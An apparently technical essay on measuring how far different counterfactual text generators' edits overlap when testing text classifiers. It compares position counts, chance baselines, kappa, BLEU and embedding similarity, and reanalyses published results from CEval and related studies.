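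Research on feature attribution offers a precedent for using two separate figures. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two attribution methods. Twenty-one mentioned different top features and 19 mentioned different signs, as when one method counts a bankruptcy towards a loan denial and another counts it against. The researchers defined feature agreement as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common, and sign agreement as the share that they have in common with the same sign. Sign agreement can't exceed feature agreement, so a low value may mean that the methods chose different features or that they gave the same features different signs. Dividing s by s + t avoids this ambiguity because it considers only the positions that both generators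 changed.

### Insertions, deletions and rewrites

The derivation compares texts position by position, but the Levenshtein distance can be smaller when shifting some words makes them match. Suppose one generator turns "a dull slow cheap film" into "a bright quick witty film" and another turns it into "a quick witty rich film". The two versions differ at three positions, but deleting "bright" and inserting "rich" turns the first into the second in only two edits. When both generators only substitute words, the tester can avoid this problem by counting the positions where the versions differ.

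Insertions and deletions require an alignment, a record of which tokens in the edited version correspond to which tokens in the original. The tester aligns each version with the original and treats the gaps between words as further positions where a generator may insert something. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, printed several generators' versions of one sentence about renting horrible videos for a laugh. Their aim was to add a place name to the sentence, not to flip a classifier, but the edits show how the counting works:

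- A token-substitution method replaced "horrible" with "youtube".
- An adversarial attack replaced "great" with "flavorful".
- Polyjuice also replaced "great" with "flavorful" and inserted "my" before "friends".

The adversarial version differs from Polyjuice's by one insertion. Their edits have sizes 1 and 2, so the size-adjusted distance is 1/3. The token-substitution method shares no edits with either, so its distance from each is 1. Madaan and colleagues' method, CASPer, rewrote much of the sentence and added "Brisbane". After such a rewrite, several alignments may be equally short but can differ in which original words they keep. Position counts are then unreliable, so it is more accurate to class the edit as a rewrite.

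Even with a clean alignment, neighbouring edits count as unrelated. If one generator changes "is dull" to "is not dull" and another changes it to "is sharp", the first inserts a word before "dull" and the second replaces "dull". Their overlap is zero, although both reverse the same complaint. Counting the phrases or clauses that each generator changed would show the overlap, but the comparison would be coarser.

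### How much overlap to expect by chance

Generators that edit many words will share some positions even if they choose them at random. In a text of L tokens, each position in B has a probability of |A|/L of also being in A, so the expected number of shared positions is

|A||B| / L.

Two generators that each replace 100 tokens of the 231-token review would share about 43 positions by chance (100 × 100/231), so their 70 shared positions exceed chance by 27. If each replaced only five tokens, they would share an average of 0.1 positions by chance, and about nine times out of ten they would share none. An overlap of zero on one lightly edited review is therefore weak evidence that two methods tend to edit different positions. With so few edits, only an average over many texts can show whether the overlap exceeds chance.

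The baseline also separates the pairs in the short review. With two edits each and nine tokens, chance gives 0.44 shared positions. Random editors would share at least one position 42% of the time, so the single position that A and B share is unremarkable. They would share both less than 3% of the time, as A and D do. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two annotators, puts such comparisons on one scale. With n shared positions and e expected ones, it is

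κ = (n − e) / ((|A| + |B|)/2 − e).

The score is 0 when overlap is at chance level and 1 when the sets of positions are identical. It is 0.36 for A and B, 1 for A and D, and −0.17 for A and C, which share no positions.

The formula assumes that every token is equally likely to change, which makes the baseline too low. Few generators would replace "the", for example. If only "plot", "dull", "and", "acting" and "terrible" are realistic candidates, L is 5 instead of 9, the expected overlap of A and B rises to 0.8, and their kappa drops to 0.17. A stricter baseline would draw random positions that match each generator's usual mix of adjectives, nouns and other word classes.

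Comparing a published overlap figure with the level expected by chance often changes how it should be interpreted. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words that attribution methods picked from news sentences, a quarter of the average sentence length. Random picks would give a feature agreement of about 0.25, and two closely related gradient methods scored well above that, at 0.61. For a dataset on criminal defendants, they compared the top five of only seven features. Chance gives 0.71 there and no two methods can score below 0.6, so a high score is little evidence that the methods are similar.

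The same reasoning applies to the finding by Ross and colleagues that MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that human experts had changed. MiCE changed about 18% of all words, so by chance it would have changed about 18% of the experts' words too. Its edits therefore overlap with the experts' more than chance would predict.

Agreement on words has no equally simple baseline, because it depends on how many replacements each generator considers. If two generators choose independently among the same three equally likely words, they will agree a third of the time. A tester can estimate a baseline by running each generator twice and comparing the two sets of edits. MiCE's rough size-adjusted distance from its own second version was 0.63, so a similar distance between MiCE and another generator need not reflect a difference in method.

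Low overlap doesn't show which method is better, either. *CID* (2025), which derives feature importance from counterfactuals, used feature agreement to compare methods' top four features on a diabetes dataset. CID agreed less with three established methods than they did with one another. The paper interprets this gap as complementary information, but without a known correct ranking, the gap could also come from error.

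### Scores that compare whole texts

BLEU, a score from machine translation, computes the share of one text's word sequences that also occur in the other, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises texts that are too short. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses BLEU to check that an edited text keeps enough of the original's wording. For comparing two edits, BLEU has the same weakness as the plain distance, since the score is 0.43 for A and B and also for A and D.

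The problem is worse for long texts, because the unedited words dominate the score. If two generators each replace two words of a 231-token review, all in different positions, the BLEU score between their versions is still about 0.96. BLEU also penalises scattered edits more than adjacent ones, since two isolated changes can break up to eight four-word sequences, while two adjacent changes break only five.

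Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning rather than wording. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. Unlike an edit count, this measure can reflect that "superb" and "great" are close in meaning. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* (2020) uses a related score, which matches texts through the embeddings of their tokens, to measure the variety among several counterfactuals for one sentence.

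A whole-text embedding may change very little when an edit flips the classifier's label. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten language models to classify a text, edit it so that their own label would change, and classify the result. In one set-up, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed its label on 89.4% of film reviews, while the average cosine similarity between the edited and original reviews was 0.982. Two edited versions that each have a similarity of 0.98 with the original must have a similarity of at least 0.92 with each other, even if they have no edit in common, because the angle between them can't exceed the sum of their angles to the original.

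Embeddings can be used to compare edits of the same text in different languages, which token counts can't do because the words don't match. Wang and colleagues used them for this reason, and because token-level distances may not work well for non-Latin scripts. They found that the language models edited English, German and Spanish texts in similar ways, and Arabic and Swahili ones rather differently. However, some of any such similarity comes from unedited content, and the encoder may cause some of any difference. When Qwen2.5 7B edited Swahili inference texts directly, the results had a similarity of 0.914 with the originals. When it edited the English texts and translated the results into Swahili, the similarity fell to 0.281. In German, it fell only from 0.889 to 0.784. Wang and colleagues attribute the general decline to machine translation, but the much steeper drop in Swahili may also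 mean that the encoder handles that language poorly.

A tester using embeddings could subtract the original text's embedding from that of each edited version and compare the two differences. This removes the part that both versions share with the original. For very small edits, however, the differences may be mostly noise.

### Comparing the kind of edit

Position counts can also understate two generators' similarity. If one generator always softens complaints about the plot and another always softens complaints about the acting, they may never edit the same word, yet both test only how the classifier responds to evaluative adjectives. Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending their diversity measure to cover the type of change, such as negation or word replacement.

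A tester could measure how similar two generators' edits are by sorting each generator's edits into types and comparing the shares. Suppose 70% of one generator's edits replace evaluative words, 20% add a negation and 10% change a number, while the other's shares are 60%, 5% and 35%. Adding up the smaller share for each type gives an overlap of 75%. The result depends on how finely the tester divides the types, and someone has to assign the edits to them. Negation deserves its own type because Wang and colleagues found that the language models often inserted a word such as "not" and left the rest alone, which frequently failed to change the label.

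This comparison can be partly automated with parse trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Generate Your Counterfactuals* counts the fewest operations needed to turn the edited text's tree into the original's. If the count ignores words, replacing one adjective with another adds nothing to it, so A and D would be treated as identical, while an inserted clause would increase it. Such a count can't distinguish praise from blame, since both can fill the same grammatical position.

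### Overlap with evidence that people marked

Kalyvas and colleagues compare edits with the passages that human annotators marked as evidence for the right label. They align the edited text with the original and count each replacement, deletion or insertion inside a marked passage as a true positive (TP) and every other edit as a false positive (FP). Their measure, Evidence-Supported Modification Precision or ESMP, is

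ESMP = TP / (TP + FP).

The measure is the share of a generator's edits that fall on human evidence. The researchers left out the share of the evidence that the generator edited, because rewarding wide coverage would conflict with the aim of making small edits.

Their experiment tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on film reviews and an inference task. Larger models flipped their own labels more often and placed more of their edits on the evidence. The rank correlation with model size was 0.87 for the flip rate and 0.78 for ESMP. With each doubling in size, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points and ESMP by about 3.

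When the model first listed the words behind its prediction and then edited only those, its edits looked more like a human explanation but were not reliably better at changing the model's answer. Compared with the plain prompt, this extra step raised ESMP in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but it raised the flip rate in only 11. With Qwen2.5 32B on film reviews, ESMP rose from 0.425 to 0.602 while the flip rate fell from 92.0% to 82.4%.

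ESMP measures the similarity between generators only indirectly. If annotators marked "dull" and "terrible" in the invented review, A and D would both score 1, B would score 0.5 and C would score 0. But two generators would also both score 1 if one changed only "dull" and the other changed only "terrible", even though their edits have no position in common. The score also doesn't depend on the choice of new word, so replacing "dull" with "boring" counts as fully supported by the evidence.

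Kalyvas and colleagues don't report a chance level, but the formula for random overlap gives one. Edits at random positions would have an expected ESMP equal to the share of the text that annotators marked as evidence, so the same score means less for a heavily marked text. The smallest Llama model's results suggest how high the chance level may be. With the plain prompt, it changed its label on only 3% of film reviews, yet a third of its edits fell on the evidence.

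Edit C has an ESMP of 0, yet it is the one that exposes a mistake. A generator with a low ESMP, whose edits mostly fall outside the evidence but still flip the classifier's prediction, may therefore add more to a robustness test than another generator with an ESMP near 1.

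## How different the edits turn out to be in published comparisons

CEval, the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, reports how far different counterfactual generators' versions of a text are from one another. Most published comparisons do not report this, so CEval is the main published evidence on whether different generators make different edits.

### What CEval measured

Nguyen and colleagues used 488 IMDB reviews, 243 negative and 245 positive, for which people had already written counterfactuals. Crowd workers had edited every review for one earlier project, and the experts who built the contrast sets had edited them for another. For a second task, they used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only crowd workers had edited those pairs. The target classifiers were two BERT models, one for each task, with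 accuracies of 89% and 90%.

The researchers considered twelve published generators. They required reproducible code and a method that works on more than one task, and they preferred methods with access to the target classifier. Only MiCE, GBDA and CREST met all three criteria. They added Llama 2 as a simple baseline. They therefore chose the four for practical reasons rather than for the variety of their edits. They ran all four with default settings and had ChatGPT rate the edits' grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5. The quality columns below give the average of the three ratings.

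| Editor | IMDB flip rate | IMDB edit distance | IMDB quality | SNLI flip rate | SNLI edit distance | SNLI quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 3.14 | 39% | 6.15 | 3.63 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 2.77 | 85% | 5.64 | 3.33 |
| GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 2.30 | 94% | 4.85 | 2.16 |
| CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 2.27 | 39% | 3.53 | 2.72 |
| Experts | 81% | 29.3 | 2.96 | – | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 2.93 | 75% | 4.06 | 3.58 |

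MiCE and GBDA, which use the target classifier while they edit, flipped nearly every review. ChatGPT rated Llama 2's text highest, above even the human editors' text, but this result calls for some caution because ChatGPT may favor text written by another language model. When the researchers repeated the ratings with Mistral 7B, the six editors ranked in almost the same order, but the two raters' scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.4 to 0.7. Repeating the ratings this way is a weak check, since Mistral 7B is also a language model and may share the bias.

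On SNLI, CREST and Llama 2 each flipped 39% of the pairs, but CREST raised the probability of the intended label by only 0.10 on average, against 0.33 for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues take this pattern to mean that edits land near the decision boundary. Another possible reason is that SNLI has three labels and the flip rate counts any change of label. An edit meant to produce a contradiction that instead produced a neutral pair would count as a flip without raising the probability of "contradiction".

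### One review and six edits

The paper includes all six versions of one difficult review, which accuses a film of using quantum mechanics to justify "nonsensical ideas". Llama 2 changed two words, "nonsensical" to "inspiring" and "denigrate" to "celebrate". The expert changed the same two words, to "futurist" and "elevate", and made several other edits, such as replacing "Sorry" with "Yes". The crowd worker changed "nonsensical" to "wise" and added a sixteen-word closing sentence recommending the film to everyone. The classifier still labeled all three versions negative.

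MiCE and GBDA both flipped the label and left "nonsensical" in place. MiCE rewrote the opening to describe an "excellent film". GBDA made changes throughout, replacing "stupid" with "beautiful" and adding a puzzling reference to "quantum experimental depression". CREST rewrote several passages and introduced "a quantum-sensical thriller", but did not flip the label.

These edits differ in location, wording and kind. A tester with only the first three would conclude that the classifier's prediction on this review is hard to change. With MiCE's version as well, the tester would learn that a compliment in the opening, along with a few other changes, is enough to change it. The length of an edit can also hide agreement. Llama 2 and the crowd worker both picked out "nonsensical", but the crowd worker's added sentence makes that edit so much longer that the size-adjusted distance between the two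 is 0.95. The researchers printed this review because most editors failed on it, so it is not typical.

### How far apart the versions are on average

For the IMDB reviews, Nguyen and colleagues computed the average edit distance between each pair of editors' versions and between each editor's versions and the originals. They included edits that failed to change the classifier's prediction. Their conclusions rest mainly on the pairs below.

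| Pair | First editor to original | Second editor to original | Between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE and GBDA | 38.82 | 64.20 | 86.52 |
| GBDA and CREST | 64.20 | 75.03 | 111.35 |
| Experts and crowd workers | 28.20 | 24.30 | 38.87 |

The researchers conclude from these distances that the experts' and crowd workers' edits are highly similar. They find MiCE closest to the human editors and so consider it the best stand-in for them. GBDA and CREST are the furthest from all the others and from each other, which the researchers take to mean that the two make largely distinct edits. Because the texts differ so much, the researchers recommend always using multiple methods to analyze a classifier's robustness. Their conclusion gives another reason for this, that the methods also perform differently.

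GBDA and CREST changed more of each review than MiCE or the human editors did, so their versions would be far from the others even if their edits overlapped as much as those of any other pair. The size-adjusted distance removes much of this effect. The ratios in the next table are calculated here from the paper's published averages, so reviews with long edits count more than reviews with short ones.

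The table also gives the share of positions that both editors changed, out of all positions that either changed. The averages give only a range for this share, and the range holds only if every edit is a substitution. For MiCE and GBDA, the average distance between the two edited versions is 16.5 edits less than the sum of their average distances from the original, so both editors changed the same 8.25 to 16.5 positions per review on average.

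The last two columns show the results expected if editors picked positions at random. These depend on the length of the reviews, which Nguyen and colleagues do not report. The lower values assume an average of 184 tokens, as in Treviso and colleagues' IMDB sample, and the upper values assume 231, as in Huang and colleagues' IMDB sample. Both also assume that random editors never choose the same new word.

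| Pair | Size-adjusted distance | Shared positions | Size-adjusted distance by chance | Shared positions by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE and GBDA | 0.84 | 9–19% | 0.87–0.90 | 12–15% |
| GBDA and CREST | 0.80 | 11–25% | 0.81–0.85 | 18–23% |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.74 | 15–35% | 0.93–0.94 | 6–8% |

GBDA and CREST are the closest pair of automatic generators in the positions they edit, although they are the furthest apart of all in tokens. This closeness seems to mean little, because they share about as many positions as chance would produce. Two generators that each change a third of a review will often change the same word by chance. MiCE and GBDA also overlap about as much as chance would produce, which is surprising because both follow the gradients of the same classifier. GBDA recomputes its gradients at every step and spreads its changes widely, which may partly explain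 why their edits differ.

The two groups of human editors agree more than chance predicts, but "highly similar" overstates their agreement. Their versions are further from each other than either is from the original, and at most 35% of the positions that either group changed were changed by both. Their versions look alike in tokens mostly because both groups made small edits.

Similarly, MiCE's versions are close to the human editors' because it makes the smallest edits of the three specialised generators. Even if it shared no edits with the experts, its versions would be at most 67 tokens from theirs on average, compared with 92 for GBDA and 103 for CREST. A short distance in tokens is therefore poor evidence that MiCE edits as people do. Ross and colleagues' earlier finding that MiCE changed about 30% of the words that experts had changed is more informative because it measures overlap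 in the words edited.

These estimates are rough. The position counts do not allow for the words that MiCE, CREST and the human editors insert and delete. After a long rewrite, the shortest alignment may also match common words such as "the" by coincidence, which makes two versions look more alike than they are. Editors are also more likely to change some words than others. If only half the tokens in a review were realistic candidates, experts and crowd workers would share about six or seven positions by chance, roughly the bottom of the observed range. However, in the shortest review that all the editors flipped, both groups replaced "terrible" with "incredible" and "trash" with "gold", which is some evidence that their agreement is real.

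### Differences between generators and between runs

CEval's diversity scores measure how much two versions of a review differ when the same generator produces both. They provide a baseline for the distances between generators, although Nguyen and colleagues do not use them this way. Two MiCE versions differ by 48.4 tokens on average, two GBDA versions by 47.6 and two CREST versions by 86.6.

Switching between MiCE and GBDA, or between GBDA and CREST, changes the text by about 40 tokens more than running one of them again. A MiCE version and a GBDA version are 86.5 tokens apart, while two versions from the same generator are roughly 48 tokens apart. GBDA and CREST versions are 111.4 tokens apart, compared with an average of 67.1 for two versions from the same generator.

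This supports the recommendation better than the raw distances do, because it separates the effect of the method from the randomness in each run. A second run of CREST changes the text as much as a switch from MiCE to GBDA does, at least when measured in tokens, so repeated runs still have some value for anyone short of time. Edit distances don't show whether either kind of variety exposes more of the classifier's mistakes.

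The averages also include failed edits. CREST left the label unchanged on 29% of the reviews and GBDA on 3%, so at least one of the two versions failed to flip the classifier in 29% to 32% of the comparisons between them. To learn whether two generators flip the classifier in different ways, a tester would need the distances for the remaining reviews alone. CEval gives no distances between editors for SNLI, where the texts are much shorter and the generators have fewer words to choose from. So all the evidence on overlap comes from one set of film reviews and one classifier. Nguyen and colleagues write that generalising their findings would take several diverse classifiers.

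### Figures that do not fit together

GBDA's average edit size appears twice in CEval, with different values. Over the reviews it flipped, the average is 46.1 tokens. Over all reviews, it is 64.20. As GBDA flipped 97% of them, the failed edits would have to average

(64.20 − 0.97 × 46.1) / 0.03 ≈ 650 tokens.

Allowing for rounding in the flip rate, GBDA's failed edits would average between 560 and 770 tokens. GBDA only replaces tokens, so it can't make more edits than a review has tokens, and a typical review has about 200. The failures, about 15 reviews, would all have to be exceptionally long ones in which GBDA replaced nearly every token. The same calculation gives believable averages for the other editors' failed edits, with 86 tokens for CREST, 24 for the experts and 20 for the crowd workers.

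Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the gap. GBDA's version of the quantum mechanics review is in lower case, with spaces around the punctuation. A distance that counted such formatting would add the same extra edits to every comparison between GBDA and another editor, but nothing in the paper shows that it did. Subtracting the 18 surplus tokens from each of GBDA's distances gives size-adjusted distances of 0.81 for MiCE and GBDA and 0.77 for GBDA and CREST, so their order stays the same. The distances between generators would fall to 68 and 93 tokens, which still exceed the within-generator averages of 48 and 67, so the main findings would hold by a smaller margin.

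Llama 2 also has two reported edit sizes. The main results give 73.9 tokens for IMDB and 6.15 for SNLI, while a separate comparison of temperatures gives 58.0 and 4.78 for what seems to be the same run, with identical flip rates and perplexity. Here the figures can be reconciled, since the main results cover only successful flips and the smaller figures may cover all texts. If they do, Llama 2's failed edits would average about 21 tokens on IMDB and 4 on SNLI, both plausible. This would also fit the statement that GBDA and CREST are the furthest from the originals, which can be true only if Llama 2's average over all reviews is below 64.20. On this reading, Llama 2 tends to fail when it changes too little, while CREST's failed edits are larger than its successful ones. Using the smaller edit size would raise the rough size-adjusted distance between two Llama 2 versions from 0.42 to 0.53,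 still below MiCE's.

Both cases show that an average edit size is hard for testers to use unless they know which texts it covers and how the distance measure treats case and punctuation.

### Studies that score each generator separately

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane tested five generators on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, SST-2 and QNLI, again with BERT classifiers. SST-2 consists of short sentences from film reviews. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence, and the classifier decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

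Two of the five generators, HotFlip and CLOSS, use the classifier's gradients to search for substitutions. HotFlip considers any token in the vocabulary, while CLOSS first has a language model suggest words that fit the context and then estimates how much each contributes in combination with others. Neither could change more than 30% of the tokens. The third generator was Polyjuice, and the other two were versions of FIZLE, which prompts GPT-4 Turbo either to edit the text directly or to name the important words first and then edit as few of them as possible. The similarity scores below equal 1 for an unchanged text and are lower for larger edits.

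| Generator | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity to original | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 88% | 0.92 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 39% | 0.69 |
| FIZLE, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 42% | 0.77 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 26% | 0.85 |

The generators' ranking depends on the dataset. Both versions of FIZLE beat HotFlip by more than 20 percentage points on film reviews, but on the question-and-answer dataset QNLI, HotFlip flipped at least twice as many texts as either. McAleese and Keane suggest that some tasks require the classifier's gradients to tell which tokens matter to it. That seems likely for QNLI, since a reader can see which adjective makes a review negative but not which word leads a classifier to label a sentence as an answer to a question. It is therefore risky to choose a single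 generator because it did well on another task.

The study does not compare the generators' edits with one another, and readers can infer very little about their overlap from its scores. On QNLI, HotFlip changed about 8% of the text and CLOSS about 5%. The size-adjusted distance between such edits could be anywhere from roughly 0.2, if HotFlip made all of CLOSS's changes and a few more, to 1, if the edits had nothing in common. Some overlap is likely because the two methods use similar search procedures, but confirming it would require the edited texts.

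Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, took the comparison to a specialist field. Their texts were sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the committee that sets US interest rates. The target classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, labels each sentence as hawkish (in favour of tighter policy), dovish (in favour of looser policy) or neutral. They tested three generators:

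- Polyjuice.
- PPLM, which steers a language model towards the target label as it writes.
- RELITC, which uses feature attribution to choose words to mask and then fills the gaps one at a time.

Each generator made up to five attempts per sentence, and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest for the target label. If no attempt reached that label, they kept one at random.

RELITC reached the target label for 74% of sentences, PPLM for 51% and Polyjuice for 34%. RELITC also made the smallest edits, with an average normalised distance of 0.14, compared with 0.31 for Polyjuice and 0.69 for PPLM. Because PPLM's edits were so much larger than RELITC's, most of what PPLM changed in a sentence has no counterpart in RELITC's version. Even if PPLM's edits included every change that RELITC made, the size-adjusted distance between the two sets of edits would be about 0.66.

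The study's most useful evidence on how the edits differ comes from its human raters. Native English speakers judged the fluency of edits to 100 sentences, and central bank employees rated a small subset for fluency and plausibility and commented on its faults. The experts' complaints differed by generator. More than half of those about Polyjuice concerned irrelevant changes, including some that replaced the subject of the sentence. PPLM often left sentences unfinished or made them sound conversational. RELITC used the right vocabulary but sometimes misused it, so that a sentence became factually wrong or contradicted itself. Dobiczek and colleagues did not measure how much the edits overlapped, but these comments come close to a comparison of the kinds of edit each generator makes. The kind of edit matters because a flip caused by a change of subject raises different questions about a classifier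 than one caused by a misused technical term.

The ratings also cast doubt on automatic measures of text quality. PPLM had the best perplexity, meaning its sentences were the most predictable to a language model, yet both groups of raters found them the least fluent. Sentences with smaller edits tended to be rated more fluent. The correlation between edit distance and fluency was −0.21 for the lay raters and −0.56 for the experts. In CEval, by contrast, Llama 2 made the largest edits and had the highest text quality. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to their specialist texts, in which a careless change is more likely to sound wrong. Another reason may be that their raters were people, while CEval used ChatGPT. The expert figures are based on only five original sentences, so they are suggestive at best.

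### Several explanations for one refused loan

Researchers who work with tabular data have compared counterfactuals directly for longer, and the comparison is easier there because every case has the same columns. Brughmans, Melis and Martens studied disagreement among ten counterfactual algorithms. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, summarise that work and illustrate it with an applicant from an Australian credit dataset whom a classifier had refused a loan. Their text mentions ten algorithms, but the printed table lists nine, one of which found no counterfactual. The other eight changed the following features, out of fourteen:

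| Algorithm | Number of features changed | Features |
|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 1 | Bank account |
| DiCE | 1 | Other investments |
| CBR | 2 | Bank account, residence time |
| NICE, sparse | 4 | Residence time, job status, employment time, savings |
| NICE, proximity | 5 | As above, plus age |
| NICE, plausibility | 7 | Age, residence time, home status, occupation, employment time, housing expense, savings |
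| NICE, no extra aim | 8 | As above, plus job status |
| WIT | 14 | All |

Of the 28 possible pairs among these eight, ten have no changed feature in common. SEDC and DiCE each found a different single change that would have secured the loan. An applicant who received only SEDC's answer would not learn that investments could have made up for the lack of a bank account.

Goethals and colleagues conclude from the example that someone could bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. This holds for the table only because WIT changed every feature, including the applicant's sex. The other seven algorithms together changed ten of the fourteen. The claim has better support from Brughmans and colleagues, who, according to Goethals and colleagues, found across several datasets and classifiers that it is feasible both to include and to exclude particular features.

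The four versions of NICE show how much a setting can matter within one algorithm. They changed between four and eight features, but whenever two versions changed the same feature, they gave it the same new value. In a text, this would mean agreeing fully on the replacement words but only partly on which positions to change. SEDC and CBR agree on the bank account, and SEDC changed the prediction with that edit alone, so CBR's change to residence time was unnecessary.

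A bank that wants to hide discrimination could exploit such disagreement by returning whichever explanation looks harmless. Goethals and colleagues describe three ways to do this without touching the classifier: switch to another technique, change its settings, or rerun a random algorithm until it produces a convenient explanation. They add that varied explanations are useful when everyone has the same goal, as when data scientists debug their own company's model. All three methods of manipulation would also work in a robustness test for text. On CEval's reviews, a vendor could report Llama 2's flip rate of 70% and leave out MiCE, which flipped practically every review.

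The tabular results show that counterfactual methods also disagree outside language, but they don't show how much the methods will disagree on text. A loan application has fourteen features, many with only a few possible values. A review has hundreds of positions and tens of thousands of possible words for each, so two methods have far more room to differ. But sentiment often depends on a few obvious words, which makes editors more likely to change the same places.

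### When the classifier is a prompted language model

The classifiers in the text comparisons so far are all BERT or its close relative RoBERTa, fine-tuned for one task. Many people now classify texts by prompting a general language model, but nobody seems to have published distances like CEval's for such a classifier. Experiments with prompted models mostly test whether a model can write counterfactuals for its own predictions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) contrasts these self-written edits with those of algorithms that swap keywords and test each swap. It evaluates the self-written edits by giving the edited texts back to the model in a new context window, which shows whether an edit flips the model's label but not whether another generator would have changed the same words.

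The multilingual experiments by Wang and colleagues compare edits that the same language model made in different languages, so they show how the language of a text affects one generator rather than how two generators differ.

The experiments by Kalyvas and colleagues come closer to what a tester needs, because each model edited the same texts under three prompting strategies. Each text therefore has several edited versions aimed at the same classifier, and a tester could measure the distances between them without generating new edits. This comparison would still be narrower than CEval's, because all the versions come from one model. A fuller test would add edits from a different language model and from a keyword-swapping search, and run the target model on all of them in fresh sessions.

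## Telling a classifier's mistake from a correct change of label

Two generators can flip the classifier on the same review with quite different edits, and only one of the flips may be a mistake. To find out which, a tester needs to know whether each edit changed the right label as well as the prediction. That gives four cases, shown here for a text that the classifier labeled correctly before the edit:

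| | Prediction changed | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Right label changed | Correct flip | Missed change |
| Right label unchanged | Faulty flip | Correct stability |

Edit A of the invented review turns "the plot is dull and the acting is terrible" into praise, so it produces a correct flip. Edit C only replaces "plot" with "script", so its flip is faulty. Replacing "dull" with "boring" leaves the review negative, so a prediction that stays negative is correct stability. Changing the review to say that the plot is "anything but dull" and the acting "anything but terrible" makes it positive. A classifier that scores words one at a time and gives no weight to "anything but" would still label it negative, which is a missed change.

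Edit B, "the plot is dull but the acting is superb", is harder to judge. Readers who give more weight to the clause after "but" will call the review positive and the flip correct, while those who give more weight to the dull plot will call it negative and the flip a mistake. Forcing a decision would add nothing, so a tester should count such flips separately as doubtful.

With three or more labels, a classifier can also flip to the wrong label. For example, an edit to an SNLI sentence pair might turn an entailment into a contradiction while the prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral". This flip counts as a mistake because the new prediction is wrong, even though the correct label did change.

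### One flip rate, two very different classifiers

A classifier that always gave the right label would flip its prediction exactly when an edit changed the correct label. Its flip rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, depending only on the edits. A classifier that labeled every text negative would never flip, so it would look perfectly robust if judged by its flip rate.

Let r be the share of edits that change the right label, m the share of those edits that the classifier misses, and φ the share of the other edits on which it flips. With two labels,

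flip rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)φ.

Suppose one generator changes the right label in 80% of texts, and the classifier errs on 10% of those texts and 10% of the rest. The flip rate is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. Now suppose another generator changes the right label in half the texts, and another classifier labels all of those correctly but also flips its prediction on 48% of the rest. The flip rate is 0.50 + 0.24, again 74%. The first classifier gives the wrong label to 10% of the edited texts and the second to 24%.

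### When people reverse a review and the prediction stays put

People wrote the human edits in CEval to reverse the correct label, so r should be close to 1. But the flip rates on IMDB were only 81% for experts' edits and 85% for crowd workers' edits, and the rate on SNLI was 75%. Nguyen and colleagues would expect a perfect flip rate, so they take the shortfall as a sign of the classifier's limitations.

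Some edits may also not have fully reversed the label. The review about quantum mechanics illustrates both explanations, since the classifier labeled both human versions negative. The crowd worker's version ends by recommending the film to everyone, so the classifier probably missed a change. The expert's version calls some of the film's statements "inspiring" but never gives a verdict on the film, so a careful reader might be unsure of its label.

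The crowd workers' edits come from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The researchers asked workers to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They inspected every edited review and rejected about 2%, as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. This check removed outright failures, but reviews with mixed sentiment could pass. For SNLI, three other workers checked the label of each pair, and the researchers settled split votes. They discarded about 9% of the SNLI data.

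Gardner and colleagues, who supplied the expert edits, had team members who had not written them label at least 100 reviews before and after editing. These people gave the intended label to 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited versions, while a BERT classifier scored 93.8% and 84.2%. People therefore disagreed with the intended label on about 6% of the edited reviews, and BERT got 15.8% wrong. Even if the label was doubtful wherever people disagreed with it, and BERT failed on all of those reviews, nearly 10 of the 15.8 percentage points would still be the classifier's mistakes.

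Kaushik and colleagues' results also suggest that few of the crowd workers' edited reviews have unclear labels, since BERT could learn to give the intended label to 95.1% of them. It did so after training on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, compared with 86.1% after training on 3,400 original reviews. Some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits, however, since another BERT model could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time.

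A third explanation for the shortfall is that the classifier mislabeled the original text. If it wrongly labels a negative review positive and an expert then makes the review positive, keeping the same label is correct, but CEval's flip rate counts it as a failure to flip. In the experiment by Gardner and colleagues, BERT labeled both versions correctly for 77.8% of the reviews. It mislabeled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, which together almost equal the share of remaining reviews, so it hardly ever got both versions of a review wrong. More than a quarter of its failures to flip therefore came from mistakes on the original.

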